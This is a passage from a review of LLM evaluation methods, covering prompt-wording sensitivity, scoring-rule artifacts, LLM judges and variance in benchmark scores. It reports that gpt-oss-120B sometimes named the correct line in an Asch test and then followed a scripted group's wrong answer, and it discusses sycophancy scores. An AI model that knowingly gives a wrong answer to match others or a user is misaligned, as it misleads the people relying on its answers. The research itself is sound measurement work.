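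Other researchers have not found a consistent direction either. According to Dobariya and Kumar's summary, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that very rude prompts lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, while GPT-4 showed no steady trend over eight levels of politeness (76.5% for the rudest and 75.8% for the politest). Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, tested three newer models and generally found higher accuracy with neutral or friendly prompts than with very rude ones, though the difference was significant only in some humanities tasks. Meincke and colleagues (2025) found that politeness sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

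Articles nevertheless turned the two-question difference into general advice. Quiroz-Gutierrez's report for Fortune, *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, did give the model and the number of questions. The United Nations University's *The Politeness Paradox* promised to explain why "being a little rude to your AI might just make it smarter". The evidence supports only the claim that particular prefixes change some models' scores, sometimes by a lot.

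### Facts the model fills in

Some confounds would remain even if a researcher wrote many wordings for each condition. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) describes one that arises when a model simulates a participant in an experiment.

A shopper who takes part in a pricing survey already has a shopping history and a usual store. If the researcher assigns prices at random, the history and store do not vary systematically with the price. A simulated shopper has only what the prompt provides, and the model has to fill in the rest. When the researcher raises the price in the prompt, the model may also imagine a more expensive store. Every paraphrase of the higher price can lead the model to the same inference, so averaging over paraphrases does not remove it.

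Gui and Toubia tested this on GPT-4o mini with 40 grocery products, each at 11 prices from zero to twice the normal price. They first asked the model to fill in facts that the current price should not affect. As the price in the prompt increased, so did the model's answers for the price the customer had paid last time, the price of a competing product, and the number of days until the product expired.

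Gui and Toubia then asked the model whether it would buy the product and put the same question to about 1,000 people. As the price rose, people bought less, but the simulated customers first bought more and then less. This pattern remained after they removed the price of zero. A researcher who trusted the simulation would conclude that raising a low price increases sales.

The prompt can be read as a question about what the customer does if somebody sets the price to a given amount, or about what the customer does when the price happens to be that amount. In the notation of causal inference, these are P(purchase | do(price)) and P(purchase | price). The answers differ because, outside experiments, prices are correlated with quality, location and many other factors. Gui and Toubia call a prompt ambiguous when it could stand for two questions with different correct answers. A better model does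 not solve this problem, since no single answer can be right for both.

Stating the missing facts is the obvious remedy, but it can create a new distortion. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a competing product, simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and never if it cost more. Real shoppers are less attentive and also care about other things. In another test, they increased the number of facts given to the model about each customer from 14 to 30. The predictions improved at first and then worsened, perhaps because the model gave too much weight to facts that a shopper would hardly think about.

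Their preferred remedy is to tell the model in the prompt that the price was drawn at random from a given range and that the customer does not know this. The change reduced the error of every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the predicted purchase probability fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still too large for most uses.

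This comparison has the weakness described at the start of this section, because the two prompts differed in more than one way. The new prompt disclosed the randomisation, but it also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers' behaviour, so either change or both could explain the improvement. A prompt with the expert role but no mention of randomisation would separate the two effects. Disclosure also does not help with every artifact. Telling GPT-4 that the order of the options was random had almost no effect on its order bias.

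### When the prompt names the experiment

A model may also know the experiment from its training data, including the usual human result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested this with classic psychology experiments. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and the material was either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure.

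One of the experiments was Solomon Asch's study of conformity, in which a participant says which of three lines matches a fourth after several other people have all given the same wrong answer. About 37% of human answers follow the group. In Bose's version, scripted agents give the wrong answer before the model replies. The table shows how often the models followed the agents, with 120 trials per figure.

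| Model | Material | Disguised | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | Textbook lines | 0% | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Invented symbols | 0% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Textbook lines | 0% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Invented symbols | 0% | 0% |

A researcher who always named the experiment would report that gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, conforms more than twice as often as people do, while one who never named it would report that the model does not conform at all. In some replies, the model identified the correct line and then explained that it was following the group anyway, so it probably had not misjudged the lines.

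Even the familiar textbook lines led to no conformity without the name. Bose does not conclude that the name works by making the model recognise the experiment, because the phrase "conformity experiment" also hints at what the model should do, much like an instruction. Giving the task a wrong name would help to distinguish these explanations, but Bose has not yet run that test.

Naming the experiment in the prompt affected some results much more than others. Framing experiments measure whether people prefer a guaranteed outcome more often when the choice is about gains than when it is about losses. For gpt-oss-120B, this difference was 2 percentage points when the prompt disguised the experiment and 62 when the prompt named it. Naming the experiment hardly changed the results for anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. The number did not affect the model's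 estimates when it could already answer the question correctly, but its estimates of invented quantities were close to the number, which may be reasonable if the prompt contains no other information. The sunk-cost effect, a tendency to continue a bad project because of past spending, was practically absent in every condition.

These results have the same problem as the politeness studies. As Bose acknowledges, the textbook and invented versions each used one fixed scenario, so a difference between them could come from the particular scenarios chosen. Only the conformity test covered more than one model. The large effect of the name on gpt-oss-120B is better supported, because it appeared with both kinds of material.

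Refusals can also create false differences between conditions. In an experiment on favouritism between groups, gpt-oss-120B refused to divide points between the groups in 23.8% of trials when the prompt named the study and gave the model no persona. With an agreeable or a disagreeable persona, it refused in about 2%. The remaining answers no longer come from comparable sets of trials, so a difference in favouritism between these conditions could come from which trials dropped out. Campbell and Stanley list unequal dropout among the threats to internal validity. An evaluator can check for it by reporting refusals separately for each condition.

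### Safety scores and the missing answer options

A condition can change the task without the experimenter noticing. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), the condition was the scaffold, software that organises several model calls into one answer. Developers usually measure safety with a single direct call, but companies often use models inside scaffolds. Gringras preregistered the hypotheses and the main analysis, then tested six leading models of early 2026 on four safety benchmarks, with direct calls and with three scaffolds. The analysis covers 60,112 answers.

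On average, 75.9% of the answers to direct calls counted as safe. The figure was 75.1% with ReAct, a scaffold that lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools, and 75.0% with a scaffold in which a second call criticises the first answer. Both differences are within the 2-point margin that Gringras set in advance for treating a scaffold as equivalent to direct calls. The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the score to 68.6%. It has the model divide the question into smaller ones, answer each in a separate call, and combine the results in a final call.

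Dividing up a task may have made models look less safe because the calls that answered the smaller questions rarely received the answer options. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. Gringras traced 150 runs, and in half of them the original text contained recognisable answer options. Such options reached the first of these calls in none of the runs, the second in three and the third in five. The final call received the whole question, but it worked from the earlier calls' answers to questions without options.

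Gringras then added the options back, with a note telling the model to consider them. The table shows how many of 200 items from two benchmarks the models answered safely or correctly.

| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
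| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered most of the loss for three models, less than half of it for GPT-5.2 and none of it for Llama 4. The missing options therefore probably explain much of the loss, but not all of it. The note also introduced a small confound, because it changed the instructions as well as the content.

To measure the effect of question format alone, Gringras ran a smaller study in which five models answered 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Gringras fixed the design beforehand but describes the study as exploratory.

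| Test | Items | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (resisting the user's opinion) | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (avoiding social stereotypes) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The scores differ by about 5 to 20 points, except on the questions about AI, where ten items are too few to conclude much. The format also changed which model looked best. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy most often in multiple-choice form (57.1%, against 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.6), but Opus led in open-ended form (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2).

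Gringras's comparison of multiple-choice and open-ended questions is good evidence that a safety score depends on how one measures it, but it does not show that models are safer when they write freely. The scoring method changed along with the question format. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while an LLM judge scored the open-ended ones, so a lenient judge could produce part of the gap. Gringras had a language model check 30 of the open-ended BBQ answers and found no lenient judgments, but acknowledges that people who do not know the original scores should rescore the answers. Seeing the options may also change a model's behaviour, for example by suggesting a sycophantic answer. We cannot tell from the study how much each explanation contributes to the gap.

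The 7.3-point loss under map-reduce is an average that hides differences between benchmarks and between models. Someone who runs these benchmarks through that scaffold will see lower scores, but most people who ask a chatbot for advice do not supply a list of answers, so the scaffold cannot lose one. The only benchmark without answer options tests whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, and its score rose by 8.4 points under map-reduce. Llama 4 nevertheless refused fewer of the harmful requests, 83.2% instead of 94.4%. Llama 4's sycophancy score improved by 18.8 points under the same scaffold, while that of Opus fell by 16.8.

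The scaffolds' internal prompts are also part of the experimental condition. In another test, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only the instructions for reviewing the answer. Strict instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy on BBQ in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points compared with direct calls. With minimal instructions, no model's accuracy changed by more than 4 points. The measured effect of "a scaffold with a critic" therefore depends partly on how the critic's instructions are worded.

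Gringras states several other limits. The scaffolds were simple and lacked outside search and other features of commercial products. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, also built much of the test software, though the loss under map-reduce was still 5.6 points when that model was excluded. An earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions. The benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, so the results do not show whether tests for deception or dangerous abilities depend on format to the same degree.

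## Prompt effects that come from the scoring rule

A prompt affects both which answer a model chooses and how it writes that answer. If the scoring rule accepts only some ways of writing a correct answer, a new prompt can lower the score even when the model chooses the same answers.

A scoring rule can make a model look very sensitive to wording when only the form of its answers has changed. Suppose a hypothetical model chooses the right option for 90% of questions under any template. When the template asks for a single letter, 99% of its replies start with an option letter. When the template just asks for a response, only 60% do. A program that reads the first character and marks a reply wrong if it isn't an option letter will report scores of about 89% and 54%. If right and wrong answers are equally readable, the score is the accuracy multiplied by the share of replies the program can read.

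### How correct answers count as wrong

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions. Asked for someone's average speed, the model Qwen2.5-7B ended its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version of this model trained further on mathematics problems wrote the letter B inside a box, a piece of mathematical markup. Both answers are right, but a program that reads only boxes counted only the second. Over 500 questions, this program put the further-trained model 30.6 points ahead, while a program that reads both forms put it 9.8 points ahead on the same outputs.

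Lyu repeated the comparison with four pairs of models, three multiple-choice tests and several publicly available programs. The average gain from the extra training was 22.5 points with those programs and 4.0 with Lyu's own. Asking for the box in the prompt only slightly reduced the share of the reported gain that came from format, from 86% to 79%. On a pair of larger models with a different type of training, almost none of the gain came from format.

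Answer-probability scoring picks whichever of the four letters is most probable as the next token. This works if the template ends with "Answer:", because a letter is then a natural continuation, but it can fail with other templates. In one template from *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), the requested reply has the form "I have chosen option [choice]", so the natural next token is "I". All four letters may then have tiny probabilities, but the most probable one still counts as the answer. The model might have named the right option later in its reply, but the program scores only the first token.

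The size of the drop depends on the model. In Verma's test, the chat-template mismatch lowered Qwen3-14B's score by 56 points, Llama-3.1-8B's by 12.6 and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6. A leaderboard that scored models this way would have penalised Qwen far more than Mistral.

Researchers first used probability scoring on early models such as GPT-3, which it suited because they followed instructions so poorly that evaluators could not interpret their free text (*Look at the Text*, 2024). For models trained to follow instructions, however, *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the first token is a poor guide to the written answer and is more sensitive to the prompt's format than that answer is. For this reason, *BenchMarker* (2026) avoids first-token probabilities and asks for a structured response that states the chosen option.

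### Twelve templates, scored twice

Hua and colleagues measured how much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from scoring. They tested four small open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. GPT-4o paraphrased the original prompts. The multiple-choice templates differed in their instructions, in whether they labeled the options with letters or numbers, and in the reply format they requested.

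They first scored the multiple-choice tests by answer probabilities. Then they gave the question, the correct answer and the model's written reply to an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which reported whether the two answers matched. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy under the probability rule ranged from 25%, the level of blind guessing, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judge's scores. This must be an error, since 12 scores that span 17 points have a standard deviation of at least 3.5. A range of 0.017 would fit.)

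The models' ranking also became more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order under every template.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Conventional rule | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Four open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | Four open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Four open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Llama 3.1 and three commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
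| MATH | All seven | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | All seven | No rule available | 0.81 |

(For NarrativeQA, the paper's text gives 0.40 under the conventional rule, but its table gives 0.59.)

On ARC-Challenge, this is strong evidence that the scoring rule caused most of the instability. It is weaker evidence that evaluators need a judge, because switching to the judge also changed what was scored, from probabilities at a single position to a written reply. A simple program that searched the written replies for the chosen option might also have removed much of the instability.

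The GPQA results do not show that prompts hardly matter. Hua and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.90 between templates when the judge scores the answers, but this includes the three commercial models, which presumably seldom trade places with the small ones. Among the four open models, the correlation is 0.50. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four models lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so the templates often disagreed by more than one swap. The models may have scored close together on such a hard test, which would make swaps easy, but a researcher choosing between similar models faces the same situation.

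Hua and colleagues also had three students mark Gemma 2's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, 68% of the MATH questions and 52% of the GPQA questions. Hua and colleagues interpret these figures as high agreement. But even with no scoring program involved, Gemma 2 was right with at least one template and wrong with at least one other on 24 of the 50 GPQA questions.

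### Stable averages, unstable answers

Rewording a question, like reordering its options, can change many answers without changing average accuracy. If a new wording turns a share g of the answers from wrong to right and a share l from right to wrong, average accuracy changes by g − l, but the share of changed answers is g + l.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much rewording changed accuracy and how often it changed the result on individual questions. They tested 13 models on two tests of factual knowledge and two of mathematics. They paraphrased the questions themselves, let the models answer freely, and compared the result for the original wording with the most common result across all wordings. Accuracy usually changed by less than five points. GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, changed by only 0.1 points, but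 the result changed for 14% of the questions.

On the factual tests, a reply could count as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer. The small model Qwen3-1.7B changed category on 22% of the SimpleQA questions but answered only about 1% of them correctly, so nearly all its changes were of this kind. Consistency can also be misleading. Hua and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini's correctness on SimpleQA was the same under all 12 templates for 88% of questions. But the model answered only 16% of the SimpleQA questions correctly in the test by Faghih and colleagues, so most of its consistency probably comes from questions it got wrong every time.

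The paraphrases may also have caused some of the changes. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, average accuracy over all wordings was 3 to 6 points below accuracy on the original for all 13 models. Human annotators judged 92% to 98% of the pairs they checked, depending on the test, to be exactly the same question, so a few paraphrases probably altered the problem. A majority vote over the wordings recovered most of the loss for most models, as one would expect if each question had at most one or two bad paraphrases. Models may also have seen the original wording in training, which would also make accuracy lower on the paraphrases than on the original.

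Even so, scoring cannot explain all of this instability, because Faghih and colleagues graded every wording the same way and treated equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. Someone who needs only the average can often ignore changes that cancel out, but those changes matter to anyone who relies on the answer to a particular question.

### The judge has a prompt too

Replacing a rigid scoring rule with an LLM judge introduces another prompt. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording of that prompt matters. They used 33 combinations of six judging task types and 12 datasets, and ran each with five judge models and five versions of the judge's prompt, for a total of 825 conditions. The five versions were the original and four paraphrases by Claude 3 Opus, which human reviewers checked to make sure they kept the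 meaning.

The study measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When the judges saw the same prompt five times, kappa was 0.89. People who rated answers under the different versions reached 0.80. The judges' agreement across the versions averaged only 0.40 in the paper's main table, with 0.69 for checking whether an answer follows from a source, 0.47 for judging correctness and 0.28 for rating open-ended responses. (The text describes a fall to 0.24, a lower figure than the table's average.)

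Subasic and colleagues then had one judge model rank four other models under the five versions, using 100 samples per task and averaging over three such sets. Kendall's tau, like the rank correlation above, is 1 when two rankings are identical.

| What the judge rated | Kendall's tau | Rank positions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended dialogue (DailyDialog) | 1.00 | 0% |
| Dialogue about set topics (Topical-Chat) | 0.83 | 10% |
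| Dialogue with personas | 0.80 | 10% |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.64 | 40% |
| Correctness of answers (SQuAD v2) | 0.18 | 43.3% |

Rankings were least stable for correctness, even though the judges agreed better on correctness than on most other tasks. This is probably because the four models answered these questions about equally well, so small changes in the scores could reorder them. Subasic and colleagues did not repeat the ranking test with an unchanged judge prompt, which would have shown how many rank changes occur by chance.

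This objection has limited force against Hua and colleagues, because their judge had the much easier task of deciding whether a reply matched a known answer. In the later study, the correctness judge rated answers from 1 to 5, so the same answer could get a 4 under one wording of the prompt and a 5 under another. That study's yes-or-no tasks concerned matters of taste, such as whether a response is interesting. Neither study varied the wording of a judge prompt that asks only whether a reply matches a known answer.

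Hua and colleagues tried a second judge, GPT-4o mini, on ARC-Challenge. The average rank correlation was 0.96 with this judge and 0.95 with the first. The choice of judge still mattered for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose scores had a standard deviation across templates of 0.5 points with the GPT judge and 2.0 when it judged its own answers. Agreement between the judge and the students was high overall, with a kappa of 0.92, but kappa was only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where the students also agreed less with one another.

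A better scoring rule can sometimes replace a judge. For MATH, Hua and colleagues used a program that simplifies expressions and checks whether they are mathematically equal, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. This was not a severe test of the rule, though, because most of the MATH templates differed only in headings such as "Problem" or "Task" and in the solved examples.

The scoring program for *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual multiple-choice benchmark, first accepted only a letter inside a specified tag. After examining the replies, the benchmark's developers added fallbacks for a letter with text after it in the tag, a letter without a tag, and phrases such as "the answer is B". A more permissive rule is not always better. The worst of Verma's three rules for mathematics answers accepted several phrases and equals signs, and it often picked up a number from the middle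 of the calculation. Checking a sample of replies by hand would reveal both missed answers and wrongly extracted ones.

### Model, prompt or scoring rule

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, attribute much of prompt sensitivity to prompts that don't state the task. Many studies of prompt sensitivity use minimal prompts in the style of the original GPT-3 paper, which present the text to classify without saying what to do with it or listing the possible labels. Pecher and colleagues compared ten minimal prompts with ten that included instructions, on three Llama models in two versions each. The table shows the mean accuracy and standard deviation across the ten prompts, computed from answer probabilities. SST2 is a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative.

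| Model and test | Minimal prompts | Prompts with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 43.6 ± 14.4 | 57.0 ± 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MMLU | 51.2 ± 20.7 | 68.9 ± 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SST2 | 69.2 ± 7.3 | 85.4 ± 4.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SST2 | 82.6 ± 5.1 | 77.6 ± 11.9 |

On MMLU, instructions nearly eliminated the variation between prompts. With minimal prompts, the labels often had probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, so the scoring rule compared words the model was very unlikely to write. When Llama 3.1 8B had to write its answer on SST2, accuracy averaged 4% with minimal prompts, because the model tended to continue the review instead of classifying it.

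Instructions did not always help. They lowered the smaller model's accuracy on SST2, increased its spread, and gave poor results on a set of news articles. Adding a few solved examples was the most reliable remedy. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that models often guessed requirements that the prompt left out, but inconsistently, and that performance fell when one prompt stated all the requirements.

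Pecher and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activity of each layer to test whether the models had computed the answer internally. With either type of prompt, the middle layers contained enough information to classify the texts well, but this information became harder to extract in the last layers. This suggests that a minimal prompt mainly disrupts how the model expresses an answer. The evidence is indirect, because a classifier trained on correct labels may find information that the model does not use.

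Given this result, the large effects of spacing and punctuation that Sclar and colleagues found may not carry over to prompts that state the task, since Pecher and colleagues count that study among those with underspecified prompts. But they note that Mizrahi and colleagues and Alzahrani and colleagues used well-specified prompts and still found large effects, though often from bigger changes.

A prompt effect can therefore have several causes at once. In the variant that Messing excluded, changing the prompt, the model's response tendencies or the length limit would each have removed much of the effect. An evaluator can isolate the scoring rule's contribution with little extra work by applying a second rule to the saved outputs, as Lyu did. If the differences between prompts disappear under the second rule, they came from the first.

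Training can change the part of a prompt effect that comes from the model rather than the scoring rule. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found that models trained on more templates per dataset performed better and varied less between templates, though each added template helped less than the one before. Choosing one good template for training did not work as well, because different models had the same best template on only about 30% of datasets.

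### How far sensitivity has fallen

When questions have a correct answer and the prompt states the task, the best recent models' scores usually vary by no more than one or two points between reasonable wordings. Sensitivity to wording has fallen much less for open-ended tasks and matters of opinion.

*Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) provides the clearest comparison across model generations. It used the same prompts for four small models, with seven or eight billion parameters each, and measured how much their outputs fluctuated. On MATH, the measure fell from 0.653 for Llama 2 to 0.375 for Llama 3.1 and 0.097 for Qwen3. On GPQA, it fell from 0.523 for Llama 2 to 0.214 for Qwen3. Accuracy on MATH rose from 12% to 77% across the same models, so outputs may have become more stable largely because the newer models knew more of the answers.

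Some of the apparent progress since 2023 comes from better scoring. Hua and colleagues retested Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that the standard deviation of its scores across prompts was 14.1 points under the conventional scoring rule and 1.8 when a judge scored the answers. They conclude that even the older models were more stable than they seemed.

Reasoning models are very stable on easy questions. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with three prompts: a plain request, an expert persona with a prescribed method, and an instruction to reply with only a letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Both passed a statistical test for equivalence within two points. But a model that gets only a dozen questions wrong has little room to vary. Two small models that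 scored around 60% also varied by less than two points, but their results were too noisy to pass the test.

*CombEval* (2026), a harder test of counting problems in mathematics, rewrites each problem and requires a model to solve both versions. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.76% lower under this rule than on the original wording alone. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lost more, even though their average scores on the two versions were similar. Faghih and colleagues likewise found that larger Qwen3 models and those that reasoned at length were more consistent, but still changed some answers.

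In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026), the choice of prompt explained at most about 0.1% of the variation in answers on GPQA and two easier tests. This figure captures only changes in the average, so answers that flip in opposite directions cancel out. Stability under paraphrase also does not extend to every small change to the input. Romanou and colleagues found that changes meant to preserve meaning could lower performance by up to about 21%.

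On open-ended tasks, wording can still change which model looks best. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to invent a creature from another planet and has LLM judges score how different it is from life on Earth. The developers tried six wordings, switching between words such as "imagine" and "picture" or "creature" and "organism". The rank correlation between model scores under two wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Each model wrote only ten responses per rewording, so part of the disagreement is due to chance.

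The evidence that judges have become more robust is even weaker. Subasic and colleagues argue that the newer GPT-5.1 has the same weakness as GPT-4o, but they tested how well the two models' judgments agreed with each other, not how much GPT-5.1's own judgments changed with the prompt.

Newer models sometimes respond more strongly to wording than older ones. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested how ending a question in "right?" changes 106 models' agreement with an opinion. The tag raised agreement by 7 points in Claude 3 Haiku and lowered it by 32 in Claude Fable 5 and 39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Five of six model families shifted in this direction. A tag question hints at the answer the speaker wants, so the newer models may be resisting pressure rather than reacting to an irrelevant detail, but the effect on the measured opinion is the same either way.

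## Measuring the uncertainty that prompt choice adds

A naive confidence interval leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompt. To include it, an evaluator has to know how much scores vary between equivalent prompts and how much of that variation the study averages out. Educational researchers solved the same problem for exams, where a pupil's mark depends partly on the questions and the examiner. Cronbach and colleagues (1972) presented their solution, generalizability theory, in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. It divides the variance of scores into components, one for each source, and uses them to predict how precise an average would be with more questions or examiners.

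### The variance of an average, term by term

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on N items, puts each item into V equivalent prompts, and runs every combination R times. If the items and prompts are random samples from larger sets and the components are independent, then:

variance of the average score = item variance/N + prompt variance/V + item-by-prompt variance/(NV) + rerun variance/(NVR)

Item variance measures how much the items differ in difficulty for this model. Another sample of items might be slightly easier, but such differences between samples shrink as N grows.

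Prompt variance measures how much the model's average accuracy over all items varies across prompts. The formula divides it by V alone because all the model's answers under one prompt share that prompt's shift.

Item-by-prompt variance arises when a wording helps on some items and hurts on others, so it partly averages out across both items and prompts. Rerun variance is the variation between identical calls, and each additional call reduces its contribution.

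An evaluator can use more prompts without making more calls. With a budget of 1,000 calls, they can run 1,000 items with one prompt, or split the items among five prompts, with 200 items each. Splitting them divides the variance that prompt choice adds to the average score by five and leaves the variance from item sampling unchanged. But the split is a poor way to measure the prompt variance, because the prompts' scores also differ by chance depending on which items each prompt received.

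### More items, worse coverage

In a hypothetical example, the standard deviation is 0.40 among items and 0.02, or two percentage points of accuracy, among prompts. Items have a standard deviation of 0.40 if a model always solves 80% of them and never solves the rest. The other two components are zero. The target score is the average over all items and prompts of the same kind.

With one prompt and 1,000 items, the items contribute a standard error of 0.40/√1,000, or 1.26 points, and the prompt contributes 2 points. The combined standard error is √(1.26² + 2²), or 2.37 points. The naive 95% interval counts only the items, so it extends 1.96 × 1.26 = 2.5 points to either side of the score. This is 1.05 times the combined standard error, and a normally distributed error falls within that range only about 70% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

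The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of items. Coverage is the share of studies in which the naive interval contains the target.

| Items | Naive interval | Coverage, one prompt | Coverage, five prompts | Correct interval, one prompt | Correct interval, five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 | 92% | 94% | ±8.8 | ±8.0 |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 | 70% | 89% | ±4.6 | ±3.0 |
| 10,000 | ±0.8 | 30% | 58% | ±4.0 | ±1.9 |

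Adding items brings the score closer to the model's accuracy under the chosen prompt, but that accuracy is typically about two points from the target. Meanwhile, the interval shrinks around the wrong value and contains the target less and less often, even though the score itself gets no worse.

Averaging over five prompts reduces the prompt's contribution to the standard error from 2 points to 0.9. The naive interval leaves out this remaining 0.9, so it still gets worse with more items. An evaluator therefore has to average over several prompts and include the prompt term in the interval.

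The correct intervals in the table assume that the evaluator knows the standard deviation among prompts. A study with one prompt cannot estimate it, and a study with five can estimate it only roughly, with a 95% interval that runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. When most of the error comes from the choice of prompt, an interval based on five prompts should extend about 2.8 estimated standard errors to either side instead of 1.96.

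### Which terms belong in the interval

The formula is for conclusions about new items and new prompts, and narrower conclusions need fewer terms. NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes this distinction for items. NIST's *New Report* defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The item term belongs only in an interval for generalized accuracy. By the same reasoning, the prompt term should be left out if the conclusion covers only the prompts in the study.

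Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much ignoring this distinction distorts the width of intervals. They tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, using two prompts and five runs per prompt. Treating a model's 495 answers to one prompt as independent produced an interval about half the correct width for new problems, but twice the correct width for those 99. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

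NIST recommends generalized linear mixed models, which other fields have long used. Such a model describes the log-odds of a correct answer as a sum of terms for the LLM's ability and the question's difficulty, and treats the difficulties as a random sample. When NIST applied the method to 22 LLMs on three benchmarks, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than a simple average did, but it relies on more assumptions.

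The method separates variation between questions from variation in repeated answers to the same question. A group of LLMs averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. When a question was repeated, their answers were more consistent on the penguin task than on the fallacy task, but their scores varied more from one penguin question to another. Neither kind of variation isolates the prompt's effect, so an evaluator who wants to measure it can run several prompts and add a prompt term to the same kind of statistical model.

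Reruns usually help more when a study compares two models than when it estimates one model's score. Zhou and colleagues found that unlimited reruns would narrow the interval for a typical model's score by only 14%, because most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on the same questions. Much of the variation in difficulty cancels out in such comparisons, and rerun noise usually makes up most of the remaining uncertainty. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest detectable difference between typical models is about 8 points if the analysis pairs answers by question, and 2 to 4 points if it also averages over reruns.

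Like the error from prompt variance, the error from the model-by-prompt interaction shrinks only with more prompts. Pairing and reruns do not remove it. In the invented comparison of Models A and B over four prompts, A's lead had a standard deviation of 5.6 points across prompts. With V prompts, the lead's standard error from this source is 5.6/√V, so establishing an average lead of 2 points would take about 30 prompts, even with unlimited items.

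*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured a similar limit for LLM judges. It defines reliability as the share of the variance in average scores that comes from real differences between the systems tested. On MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, a single judge drawn from a panel of nine could not reach a reliability above 0.60 with any number of items. For a panel of six current models, the ceiling was 0.80. The limit arises because judges favour different systems, an effect that enters the formula in the same way as prompts favouring different models. The ceiling rose to 0.99 when the judges compared two responses instead of rating one at a time.

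### From a pilot study to a better design

Messing applies generalizability theory to LLMs and calls the approach "total evaluation error", after a framework that treats every stage of a survey as a source of error. The evaluator first runs a small pilot study with several prompts, judges or other features that could vary in practice, and estimates the variance components with a mixed-effects model. The evaluator then puts these estimates into an extended version of the formula above to calculate the expected standard error for any other number of items, prompts, judges and reruns. This allows designs to be compared by cost before paying for the full study.

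Messing demonstrates the method on four benchmarks, and wording matters to a very different degree in each.

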